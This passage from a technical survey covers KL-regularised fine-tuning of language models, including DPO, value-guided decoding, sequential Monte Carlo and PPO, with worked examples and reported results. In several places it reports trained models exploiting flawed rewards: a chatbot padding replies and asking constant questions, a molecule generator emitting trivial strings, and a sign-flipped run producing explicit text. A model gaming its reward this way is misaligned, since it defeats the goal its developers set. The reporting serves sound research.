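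Dvijotham and Todorov compared their method with three earlier ones on grid worlds with obstacles, and theirs was the fastest. The expert solved a conventional decision problem, so the linearly solvable model was only an approximation, but the inferred policy's cost was still within 6% of the optimum on a grid of size 9 and within 0.3% on a grid of size 40. A fourth method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which they proved solves the special case with uniform passive dynamics, gave the same result as theirs but took about 20 times as long. All the methods received the expert's exact visiting frequencies, so the test does not show how well they work with few observations.

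In their setting, the policy and the passive dynamics determine the state costs uniquely. For text, the log-ratios show only how much better one complete answer to a prompt is than another, not which token the difference comes from. Neighbouring cells of a grid share possible next cells, which links their costs, but different unfinished texts have no possible next text in common. One can therefore move some reward from the last token of a text to an earlier one without changing the optimal policy. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the policy either.

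### Direct preference optimisation

When people compare answers, their judgements can show only the differences between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method based on this fact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines the last two stages of RLHF, training the reward model and reinforcement learning, into a single step.

The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, which most reward models use as well. It makes the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the difference in reward:

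P(y₁ preferred) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Solving the tilted distribution for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the one that nobody can compute exactly. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and disappears from the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Replacing the unknown optimum π* with the model in training, π, and maximising the probability of the observed choices gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

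loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y₊|x) / π0(y₊|x) ) − β · log( π(y₋|x) / π0(y₋|x) ) ).

In the two-token example, BB earns 1 and AA earns 0, so people who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer BB 73% of the time. At the start of training, π equals π0, so both log-ratios are zero and the model predicts 50%. At the optimum, the scaled log-ratios are 0.62 for BB and −0.38 for AA. They differ by exactly 1, so the model predicts 73%.

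Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model's log-ratios rank wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model degenerate. The method needs no separate reward model and no new samples during training.

The minimum of the loss is the KL-control optimum if the comparisons are unlimited and cover all answers, and if people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. With a finite set of comparisons, the loss constrains the model only on the answers in that set. It does not measure the KL divergence on texts that the model itself would write, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling such texts and penalises the divergence on them directly.

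Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual algorithm for RLHF. The cleanest test used film reviews, with a classifier of positive sentiment as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached a higher reward than the other methods at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier itself.

GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These margins are small, and two people judging the same pair of summaries agreed only 65% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO is sensitive to its settings. The results are good evidence that DPO can match PPO at this scale with a much simpler training procedure, and weaker evidence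 that DPO is better.

The derivation also assumes that no user or tool replies at random in the middle of the text. If one does, the sum of the model's log-ratios equals the reward, minus the value of the prompt, minus the amount by which the replies turned out better or worse than expected. This last term differs between two conversations, so it does not cancel. It is zero for a deterministic tool.

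Xiong and colleagues applied multi-turn direct preference learning to mathematics with a code interpreter, which should keep this term small. Training raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. A stronger 9-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively.

### Credit for single tokens

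DPO compares complete answers, but the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) therefore interpreted the trained model as having learned a value for every token. They proved that rewards and optimal logits correspond one-to-one in the token-by-token problem. Every language model is thus the optimal policy for some reward, although that reward may be erratic and useless.

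*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies the same idea to prompts. Adding a description such as "concise" or "formal" to a prompt changes the model's probabilities, so the description also has an implied reward. Given a few pairs of answers that a user has compared, the method searches for the descriptions that most increase the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a new prompt, it reuses the descriptions from the most similar earlier prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the extra steps take about 5% of the time needed to respond.

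Rafailov and colleagues (2024) illustrated what the token values contain with a Reddit post by someone who had received a job offer of $38,000. They altered a correct summary of the post so that it described a management job at $250,000. A model trained with DPO gave distinctly different log-ratios to the tokens for the wrong salary and position, and similar ones to the rest, although nobody had marked individual errors in the training data. The result is striking, but it comes from a few examples that the researchers inspected, and they did not measure an error rate.

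They also tested a consequence of the theory. If the log-ratios contain the values, searching for a text with a high probability under the trained model should resemble searching for one with a high reward. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable unfinished texts at each step. With five texts, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 10–15% more often than without the search. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and GPT-4 preferred them less often, probably because the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned values.

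The token-level view also explains why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training. The log-ratio log(π/π0), averaged over texts from the reference model, is −KL(π0||π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the two-token example, it falls from 0 to −0.41. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so these answers are typical of its output and lose probability on average. The DPO loss still decreases because the rejected answers lose more probability.

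*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that preferences between complete answers contain no direct information about unfinished ones. In theory this is harmless, because the probabilities of all complete texts determine the probability of every token. In practice, a dataset covers a tiny part of the possible texts, and a model can rank two complete answers correctly while giving poor probabilities to their opening words. The model generates those words first, so errors in them can matter more than the ranking suggests.

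## Learning value functions over partial texts

Computing z for every unfinished text takes far too much computation, but a neural network can learn from examples to estimate z or something close to it. The earliest such methods trained a new model that both estimated values and generated the sequence. Later methods leave the reference model unchanged and use a separate network to steer it as it generates text.

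### Three update rules

Sequence Tutor, by Jaques and colleagues, starts with three copies of a recurrent network that has learned to predict the next token. One copy stays frozen as the reference model π0. Another becomes the value network, which reads the sequence s so far and outputs a number for each possible next token a. The last copy, the target network, slowly follows the value network and supplies estimates of what comes later. Training moves the value network's output towards a target. Jaques and colleagues compared three:

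Q(s, a) ← log π0(a|s) + r(s, a)/β + γ · max over a′ of Q(sa, a′)

Ψ(s, a) ← log π0(a|s) + r(s, a)/β + γ · log Σ exp Ψ(sa, a′)

G(s, a) ← r(s, a)/β + γ · log Σ π0(a′|sa) · exp G(sa, a′),

where γ is a discount factor and a′ is the token after a.

The rule for Q is ordinary Q-learning with the reference model's log-probability added to the reward. It optimises the simpler objective from the previous section, which omits the new policy's entropy. The program exponentiates and normalises the Q values to get sampling probabilities. Ψ-learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning rule with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which restores the entropy term. Exponentiating and normalising Ψ gives the KL-control optimum directly. G-learning splits Ψ into log π0 + G and learns only G, so the program must multiply exp G by π0 to generate each token. If there is no discounting and the reward comes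 only at the end, G(s, a) is log z(sa), where z is the function that Z-learning estimates.

In the two-token example, Ψ-learning and G-learning both start with B 39% of the time, which is the optimal rate. Sampling from the Q values starts with B 51% of the time, because Q values take the maximum over continuations and so count only the best one for each token. All three methods give the same probabilities for the last token, since nothing follows it.

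The names Ψ-learning and G-learning come from earlier algorithms that used different references. The original Ψ-learning, by Rawlik and colleagues, used the policy from the previous round. Fox and colleagues introduced G-learning in 2015, with a uniform reference, to reduce the overestimation of values. Sequence Tutor seems to have been the first to use either algorithm with deep networks and a trained reference model.

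### Melodies and molecules

For the melody study, Jaques and colleagues trained the original network on 30,000 songs. They based the reward function on textbook rules of composition, with a penalty of 100 for each excessively repeated note and a reward of 3 for a unique highest or lowest note. They set β to 0.5 and generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

| | Original network | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
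| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The learners followed the heavily weighted rules and neglected some others. In 192 ratings of pairs of melodies, listeners significantly preferred all three learners to the original network. They also preferred Q and Ψ to G, but the ratings of Q and Ψ did not differ significantly, so the theoretically correct treatment of entropy brought no audible gain over the simpler rule.

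Ψ- and G-learning have the same optimum, so the difference in their results must come from training, perhaps partly from the starting weights. With the original network's weights, Ψ-learning starts at the reference policy, while G-learning starts close to π0 squared, which puts even more probability on the tokens that were already likely under the reference model.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the composition rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the reference model, about the same as picking at random from the 38 options. The other learners scored higher, so they had kept some of what the original network had learned about songs. But the listeners did not rate the rules-only melodies, so the ratings cannot show how much the reference model contributed to the improvement.

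The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward four notes ahead counted for a sixteenth of its value. The models were therefore trained on a problem that gave later rewards much less weight than the undiscounted one from which Jaques and colleagues derived their rules.

For molecules, Jaques and colleagues used Ψ-learning with a discount factor of 0.95 and β = 2.85. The reward combined chemical validity, ease of synthesis and measures of how drug-like a molecule was. The model at first exploited this reward by writing just "N" or a long carbon chain ("CCCCC…"), which scored unrealistically high on one of the measures. They then added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer carbon chains, than any in the training data.

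After that, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesize. But their overall drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model had moved towards simple, carbon-rich molecules. The KL penalty probably did little to prevent this, since carbon was already very likely under the reference model.

### Learning from recorded conversations

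Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same approach to chatbots that learn from a fixed set of conversations. Using fixed data lets developers test a model before releasing it to the public and try new rewards without collecting new conversations, but it also makes Q-learning unreliable.

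The difficulty is that the maximum in the target tends to select overestimates. Suppose that 20,000 tokens all have a true value of zero and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest estimate will then be around 4. A model that can explore will sample that token, and the low return will correct the estimate. With fixed data the error stays, and training passes it back to earlier tokens. The worst errors tend to be on tokens that rarely occur in the data, so the model drifts towards text that the data covers least.

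KL-control helps in two ways. The log π0 term lowers the value of tokens that are improbable under the reference model, which are often the ones missing from the data. Replacing the maximum with a soft average also reduces the overestimation. In the example, the average in G-learning would be too high by at most 0.5, whatever the reference probabilities.

Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They computed the rewards afterwards, mostly from the users' positive sentiment, laughter, number of words typed and conversation length. They also included a reward for asking questions. When a model's reply ended, the program added the user's recorded answer to the text before estimating the value of what came next. Because training minimises a squared error, it averages V over the possible answers, which is the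 correct way to treat answers that the model does not control.

Ninety paid workers then chatted with the trained models and gave 718 ratings. They scored five qualities from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 5 to 35.

| Learner | Quality | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning, lowest of several noisy estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| Best of several tokens sampled from the reference | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
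| KL-control, Q | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL-control, Ψ | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL-control, Ψ, average of several references | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.44 |

The totals have margins of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the ranking among the three KL-control models means little. As a group, they did significantly better than the others. Plain Q-learning had learned to collect reward by asking a question in every turn and always writing the maximum of 30 tokens, much of it nonsense. The KL-control models wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

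According to a footnote, however, the trained models elicited more positive reactions than the reference model, but their quality ratings were no better. In this experiment, the KL term mainly prevented reinforcement learning from ruining a working model. The choice of reward also seems to have mattered. A model trained only on the users' sentiment had the highest total, 15.40, compared with 13.00 for one trained on explicit votes, which people rarely cast.

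### Steering a frozen model

A learned value can also steer a language model without changing it. The optimal policy is π0(a|s) · z(sa) / z(s), so one can multiply each of the model's next-token probabilities by an estimate of z(sa) and normalise. The network that supplies the estimates can be much smaller than the language model, and a developer can replace it when the reward changes.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a simpler quantity than z. Their "prefix scorer" estimates V0(s), the average reward when the reference model finishes the text, and the sampling probabilities are proportional to

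π0(a|s) · exp( V0(sa)/β ).

Controlled decoding averages the reward before exponentiating it, whereas z averages exp(r/β). Averaging first was correct for the lottery ticket because the controller could not influence the draw. Here it treats the later tokens as chance, even though they are the model's own choices and controlled decoding will steer them too. The rule is optimal for the objective that Mudgal and colleagues set, which considers one token at a time and assumes that the reference model writes the rest, but in general it does not solve the KL-control problem for whole answers.

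Zhou and colleagues built a small example in which the difference matters. Going left always gives a reward of 0.1. Going right gives a reward of 1 if the next choice is also right, which happens 5% of the time under the reference model, and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding prefers going left. The calculation below uses β = 0.1 and a reference model that first goes left or right with equal probability.

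| | Weight of left | Weight of right | Goes right | Expected reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding | e¹ = 2.7 | e^0.5 = 1.6 | 38% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| KL-control optimum | e¹ = 2.7 | 0.05 · e¹⁰ + 0.95 = 1,102 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

As β shrinks, controlled decoding goes left more often and its reward falls to 0.1. When β is large, the two rules give nearly the same probabilities. In the two-token example with β = 0.5, controlled decoding starts with B 36% of the time instead of 39%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) restates the identity that the shortfall in the objective always equals β times the KL divergence from the policy to the optimum. In the table, that divergence is about 3.1 nats.

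Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in one of two ways. The first, taken from an earlier method called FUDGE, fits the score of every partial text to the final reward of an answer that the reference model wrote. The second, CD-Q, fits it to the average score one token later, so it can learn from text from any source.

The scorer can guide generation token by token or block by block. In the token-by-token method, one call to the scorer at each step adjusts the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. In the block-by-block method, the reference model writes K short continuations, and the program keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. When the reward was the length of the answer, six continuations per block did about as well as best-of-n sampling with 50 complete answers, at a similar KL divergence. With the block-by-block method, the user also waits for only one block before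 text begins to appear.

The results were weaker on a more realistic reward, for helpful and harmless replies. Steering token by token helped little, while steering by blocks helped substantially but did not match best-of-n. One likely cause is noise in the learned values. When predicting which reply people preferred, the scorers were right 63% of the time and the reward model 71%. The scorers did work on larger models from the same family without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues could also combine a scorer for helpfulness with one for length and change the weight given to each during generation, which would require new training if the rewards were built into the model.

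### Q♯: learning the distribution of rewards

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, estimates z itself. Its network predicts the whole distribution of final rewards that the reference model would obtain from a partial text. For a mathematics problem with a reward of 1 or 0, this is just the probability p of a correct answer, and

z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β).

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this gives the 1,102 in the table above. Since p does not depend on β, one trained network works for every value of β.

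To collect training data, the currently steered model writes the beginning of an answer, up to a random point, and the reference model finishes it. The network learns to predict the reward from the partial texts that end after that point. The steered model writes the beginning because it will reach partial texts that the reference model seldom writes. Since the reference model always finishes the answer, the correct prediction for a given partial text never changes during training. In Q-learning, the targets shift with the network's own estimates, which can make training unstable. Two rounds of data collection were enough in practice.

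Zhou and colleagues steered Llama models with 8 billion parameters, using a value network with 1 billion, on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. Their comparison, with KL divergences in nats, was:

| Model and test | Alone | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
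| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ is only slightly more accurate than controlled decoding, but it moves the model less than half as far from the reference, which is roughly what the theory predicts. The same small network also raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, but it improved the older Llama 3 of that size by less than one percentage point.

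Generating a token takes one pass through the reference model and at least one through the value network. Zhou and colleagues tried one version of the value network that outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once and another that evaluates each candidate token separately. The second version takes more computation per token but was about one percentage point more accurate.

They also tested whether steering can correct a flawed strategy learned in ordinary training. The model sees a list of connections that form a star with several arms, and has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. Ordinary training teaches it to pick an arm at random and follow it, which succeeds one time in five if there are five arms. A policy-gradient method and a variant of DPO did no better, and the success rate of DPO itself fell to zero. Q♯ and controlled decoding both came close to 100%. They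 do equally well here because the outcome is practically certain once the model has chosen an arm, so averaging before or after exponentiating gives the same value.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A learned value always contains errors, and a model that generates a single text cannot undo a bad choice. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, instead generate many texts at once and shift computation to the promising ones. They call the value estimate ψ a twist. The optimal twist equals z up to a constant factor and satisfies the same linear equation. The simplest form of the method works as follows.

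1. Start K copies of the prompt.
2. Extend each copy by one token drawn from the reference model.
3. Give each copy the weight ψ(sa)/ψ(s), the factor by which the new token changed its estimated value.
4. Draw K texts from these copies in proportion to their weights, with replacement. Some texts now occur several times and others not at all.
5. Repeat until the texts are complete, using the actual exp(r/β) in place of the twist in the last weight.

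Suppose we run ten copies of the two-token example, using the exact z as the twist. On average, eight start with A and get a weight of 1.64/2.15 = 0.76 each, and two start with B and get a weight of 4.19/2.15 = 1.95 each. The two that start with B have 39% of the total weight, so after resampling, about four of the ten texts start with B, as under the optimal policy.

This resembles Kappen's simulation, in which particles disappear when their costs are high. But Kappen's particles disappeared based only on costs already incurred, which for text would mean no selection until the last token. The twist allows selection much earlier. Because the last weight uses the real reward, the samples approach the tilted distribution as K grows even if the twist is poor, though a poor twist requires a larger K.

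Drawing new tokens from π0 · ψ instead of the reference model, as G-learning does, makes the weights much more even. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a rare event, a children's story that a classifier labels toxic with more than 99% confidence. Finding exact samples with the unsteered model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Resampling with a learned twist eventually produced nearly exact samples, and drawing tokens from π0 · ψ did so with a K orders of magnitude smaller. In that case, resampling made no noticeable difference because the twist had already guided each token.

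Contrastive twist learning trains the twist ψ by raising it on partial texts from the tilted distribution and lowering it on partial texts from the distribution that the current twist defines. On average, ψ stops changing when the two distributions match. Samples from the tilted distribution are usually unavailable, so the method approximates them with complete texts weighted by their true rewards.

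Most studies of steering report rewards, but Zhao and colleagues could also estimate how far each method was from the tilted distribution. For one-star product reviews, single texts drawn from π0 · ψ had a divergence of 0.55 nats from that distribution, compared with 1.04 for PPO. On a version of the toxic-story task, PPO was slightly closer, at 0.98 nats against 1.11, though the twist did better when they measured the divergence in the other direction. For filling in missing text, training a policy directly on exact samples worked best. The language models were small, with 33 million parameters for the stories, and the texts were short, so the results may differ for long answers.

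### How accurate the value has to be

Like errors in a model's logits, errors in a learned value can build up over a long text. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the total error can reach a factor of almost 14,000.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove a theorem to this effect. They measure the Bellman error, the amount by which an estimate violates the linear equation for z at a single step. Without guidance, the computation needed to sample accurately can grow exponentially with the number of steps T. If the Bellman error is at most on the order of 1/T, the computation needed by sequential Monte Carlo grows only polynomially. This condition is easier to meet when each step is a whole sentence instead of a token. An answer of 20 sentences allows errors of around 5% per step, while one of 1,000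 tokens allows only around 0.1%.

They also prove that steering a single text, as token-by-token controlled decoding and Q♯ do, cannot come arbitrarily close to the tilted distribution unless the value function is perfect. Extra computation helps only if the method can correct its errors, for example by increasing K or adding a Metropolis–Hastings step. This step generates a complete new text, then keeps either the new or the old one, with probabilities that compensate for the errors in the steering.

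In Zhu and Lu's bounds, halving the remaining error doubles the work for sequential Monte Carlo, but adds only a fixed amount for Metropolis–Hastings. The work also grows with L, the largest factor by which the estimated value can change in one step. It grows as L⁶ for sequential Monte Carlo and in proportion to L for Metropolis–Hastings. These are upper limits, so they do not establish which method is faster on a given task. VGB, from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, backtracks at random and has a similar bound, but setting it up requires knowing the size of the errors in advance.

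The quality of the value still matters when samples are corrected. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) points out that a poor twist can produce texts further from the target than unsteered ones, which leaves more to correct.

The value network need not add much computation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) attaches the twist to the main network as a small extra output, which takes less than 5% of the main network's running time. That paper uses diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence in several passes, but Zhao and colleagues' twists for next-token models can also share a network's computations across the vocabulary. In sequential Monte Carlo, generating the K texts usually takes more computation than evaluating the twists.

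*Sampling for Quality* (2026) estimates the future reward of a partial program without a learned value function, by having the model write continuations and scoring them. It also adds Metropolis–Hastings steps. With three 7-billion-parameter models, this method solved 9 to 15 percentage points more of the HumanEval programming tasks than sequential Monte Carlo that scored only the text so far. The comparison does not separate the benefit of looking ahead from that of the Metropolis–Hastings steps, because the baseline had neither. Looking ahead also requires generating text and then discarding it, which a learned value function avoids.

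## Policy gradients with a KL penalty

Steering a frozen model with a learned value takes extra computation for every token it generates. RLHF usually changes the model's own parameters instead, so that the trained model can generate text without the learned value. It does this with policy gradient methods, which sample texts from the current model, score them, and adjust the parameters to make higher-scoring texts more likely. These methods never compute the desirability z, because the KL penalty is included in the scores.

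### One training step

In the standard procedure, which uses PPO, one step goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the current model π writes an answer to each.
2. The reward model scores every complete answer.
3. The frozen reference model π0 computes the probability it would have given each token in these answers. Every token then receives the reward −β · log(π/π0), and the last token also receives the reward model's score.
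4. A value network estimates the reward still to come from each unfinished text. The advantage of a token is the amount by which the reward from there on exceeds this estimate.
5. The program changes the parameters of π to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one.

Step 3 uses only the token the model sampled. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much memory, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) explains.

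Take the two-token example again, with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for texts that end in B. Suppose that training has so far raised the probability of starting with B from 0.2 to 0.3, of B after an A from 0.1 to 0.2, and of B after a B from 0.5 to 0.7. With exact expected values in place of the network's estimates, two sampled texts give these advantages:

| Token | π | π0 | Reward at this token | Reward from here on | Expected | Advantage |
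|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB, first B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| BB, second B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| AA, first A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| AA, second A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

The update makes BB more likely and AA less likely. AA still receives a small positive reward because training has already lowered the probability of its tokens. This reward is the refund in Todorov's payment scheme. The expected value at the start, 0.31, is the current value of the KL-control objective. It lies between the reference model's 0.18 and the optimum of 0.38.

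### Why the penalty can count as reward

If R(y) is a fixed reward for each text, the slope of its average with respect to the model's parameters is

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

A program can estimate the right-hand side from samples. But the penalised reward, r − β · log(π/π0), is not fixed, because it contains π. Changing the parameters changes how often the model writes each text and also the penalty on that text, so the full gradient has two terms:

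∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π] + E[∇R].

Neither r nor π0 depends on the parameters being trained, so the last term is −β · E[∇log π]. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof that it is zero:

E[∇log π] = Σ π · (∇π/π) = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a small increase in the probability of heads raises log π(heads) at a rate of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and lowers log π(tails) at a rate of 1/0.1 = 10. Heads comes up nine times as often, so the average rate of change in log π is 0.9 · (1/0.9) − 0.1 · (1/0.1) = 0.

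A program can therefore compute the penalty, treat it as a constant, and pass it to any reinforcement learning algorithm as ordinary reward. For the same reason, subtracting the expected value in step 4 reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The cancellation depends on the logarithm, and most other penalties that contain π have a gradient of their own that a program must include.

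### PPO's limit on each update

Generating text is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model π is no longer the model πold that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage A by the ratio w = π/πold, and limits the ratio by maximising

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip replaces values outside the given range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%.

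This limit controls how much the model changes per batch, because πold is updated with every batch. The KL penalty depends on the total change from π0, which stays fixed. A token whose probability rises 20% per batch can go from 0.01 to 0.38 in 20 batches without exceeding PPO's limit. By then, its KL penalty is 3.6β each time the model generates it.

Papers don't always distinguish the KL penalty from PPO's limit. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the KL divergence from a recent copy of the model, which the program replaces periodically. This penalty has much the same role as PPO's limit. Like the moving reference of Rawlik and colleagues, it does not hold the policy near its starting point.

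### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first used this procedure with a reward model trained on people's choices between texts. They trained versions of GPT-2 with up to 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used the penalty to keep the model's output varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

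They scaled the reward to have a variance of 1 on the reference model's texts, which makes β easy to interpret. At β = 0.1, which they used for news articles, the penalty for 10 nats of divergence equals one standard deviation of reward. At β = 0.03, which they used for Reddit posts, the penalty reaches that size at about 33 nats.

With a fixed β, training runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let β adapt:

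e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 11, the penalty coefficient β rises by 1%. Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 adjustments. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptive writing, over continuations of 24 tokens.

People preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons per style to the original 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The summarization results were less convincing because the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, though people preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

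They also checked how close PPO comes to the theoretical optimum. In a test with a known reward, they drew many texts from the reference model and weighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the reward of the tilted distribution. After two million training samples, the usual number in their experiments, PPO was still clearly below the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. The check worked only for small divergences, because at larger ones the estimate needs too many samples, as in Kappen's simulations.

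In one overnight run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL penalty still kept the model close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text, in fluent prose.

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the method to larger models with β = 0.05 and collected the comparisons in large batches instead of continuously. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned from examples. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT with β = 0.02. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training also included some next-word prediction,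 which preserved scores on public benchmarks better than a higher β did.

These comparisons show that the whole procedure works, but they do not isolate the effect of the penalty. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so its falling values do not show that later models moved further from their references. Adaptive coefficients also remained in use. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) started them between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded runs whose final divergence exceeded 20, because large divergences tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

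### Influence or rediscovery

The objective matches Todorov's and Kappen's, but that doesn't show that the people who trained language models got it from them. Jaques and colleagues did take it from Todorov and Kappen. *Sequence Tutor* has KL-control in its subtitle, cites both men, and takes its Ψ-learning from Rawlik and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow Jaques's two papers in using a KL constraint, but they cite neither Todorov nor Kappen. They write down the tilted distribution as the optimal policy but, as Korbak and colleagues point out, give no source or derivation for it.

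In 2022, Korbak and colleagues restored the link to KL-control, citing Todorov and Kappen and proving that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to the tilted distribution. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe a continuous line from the control literature through Jaques to Ziegler. By contrast, Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, writes that work on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered these results independently".

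The two accounts are compatible if one separates the penalty from the theory of why it works. The penalty has a documented path from control theory to InstructGPT through Jaques, but the theory seems mostly not to have been passed on with it. The formula for the optimum also has older sources in statistics and physics, where Dymetman traces it to the Boltzmann distribution. Anyone who knows those fields can derive it in a few lines, so its appearance in Ziegler's paper is weak evidence of influence from control theory. Citations are imperfect evidence too, since people do not cite everything they know.

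### Three estimates of one divergence

PPO adds the log-ratio to the reward. Some later algorithms put an estimate of the KL divergence directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and let the software differentiate it. There are three common estimates, which John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, compared in a 2020 blog post. Each uses a single sample from π and the ratio ρ = π0/π. For the 90% coin and a fair reference coin, they are:

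| Name | Formula | Value for heads | Value for tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log ρ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | ½ · (log ρ)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − log ρ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

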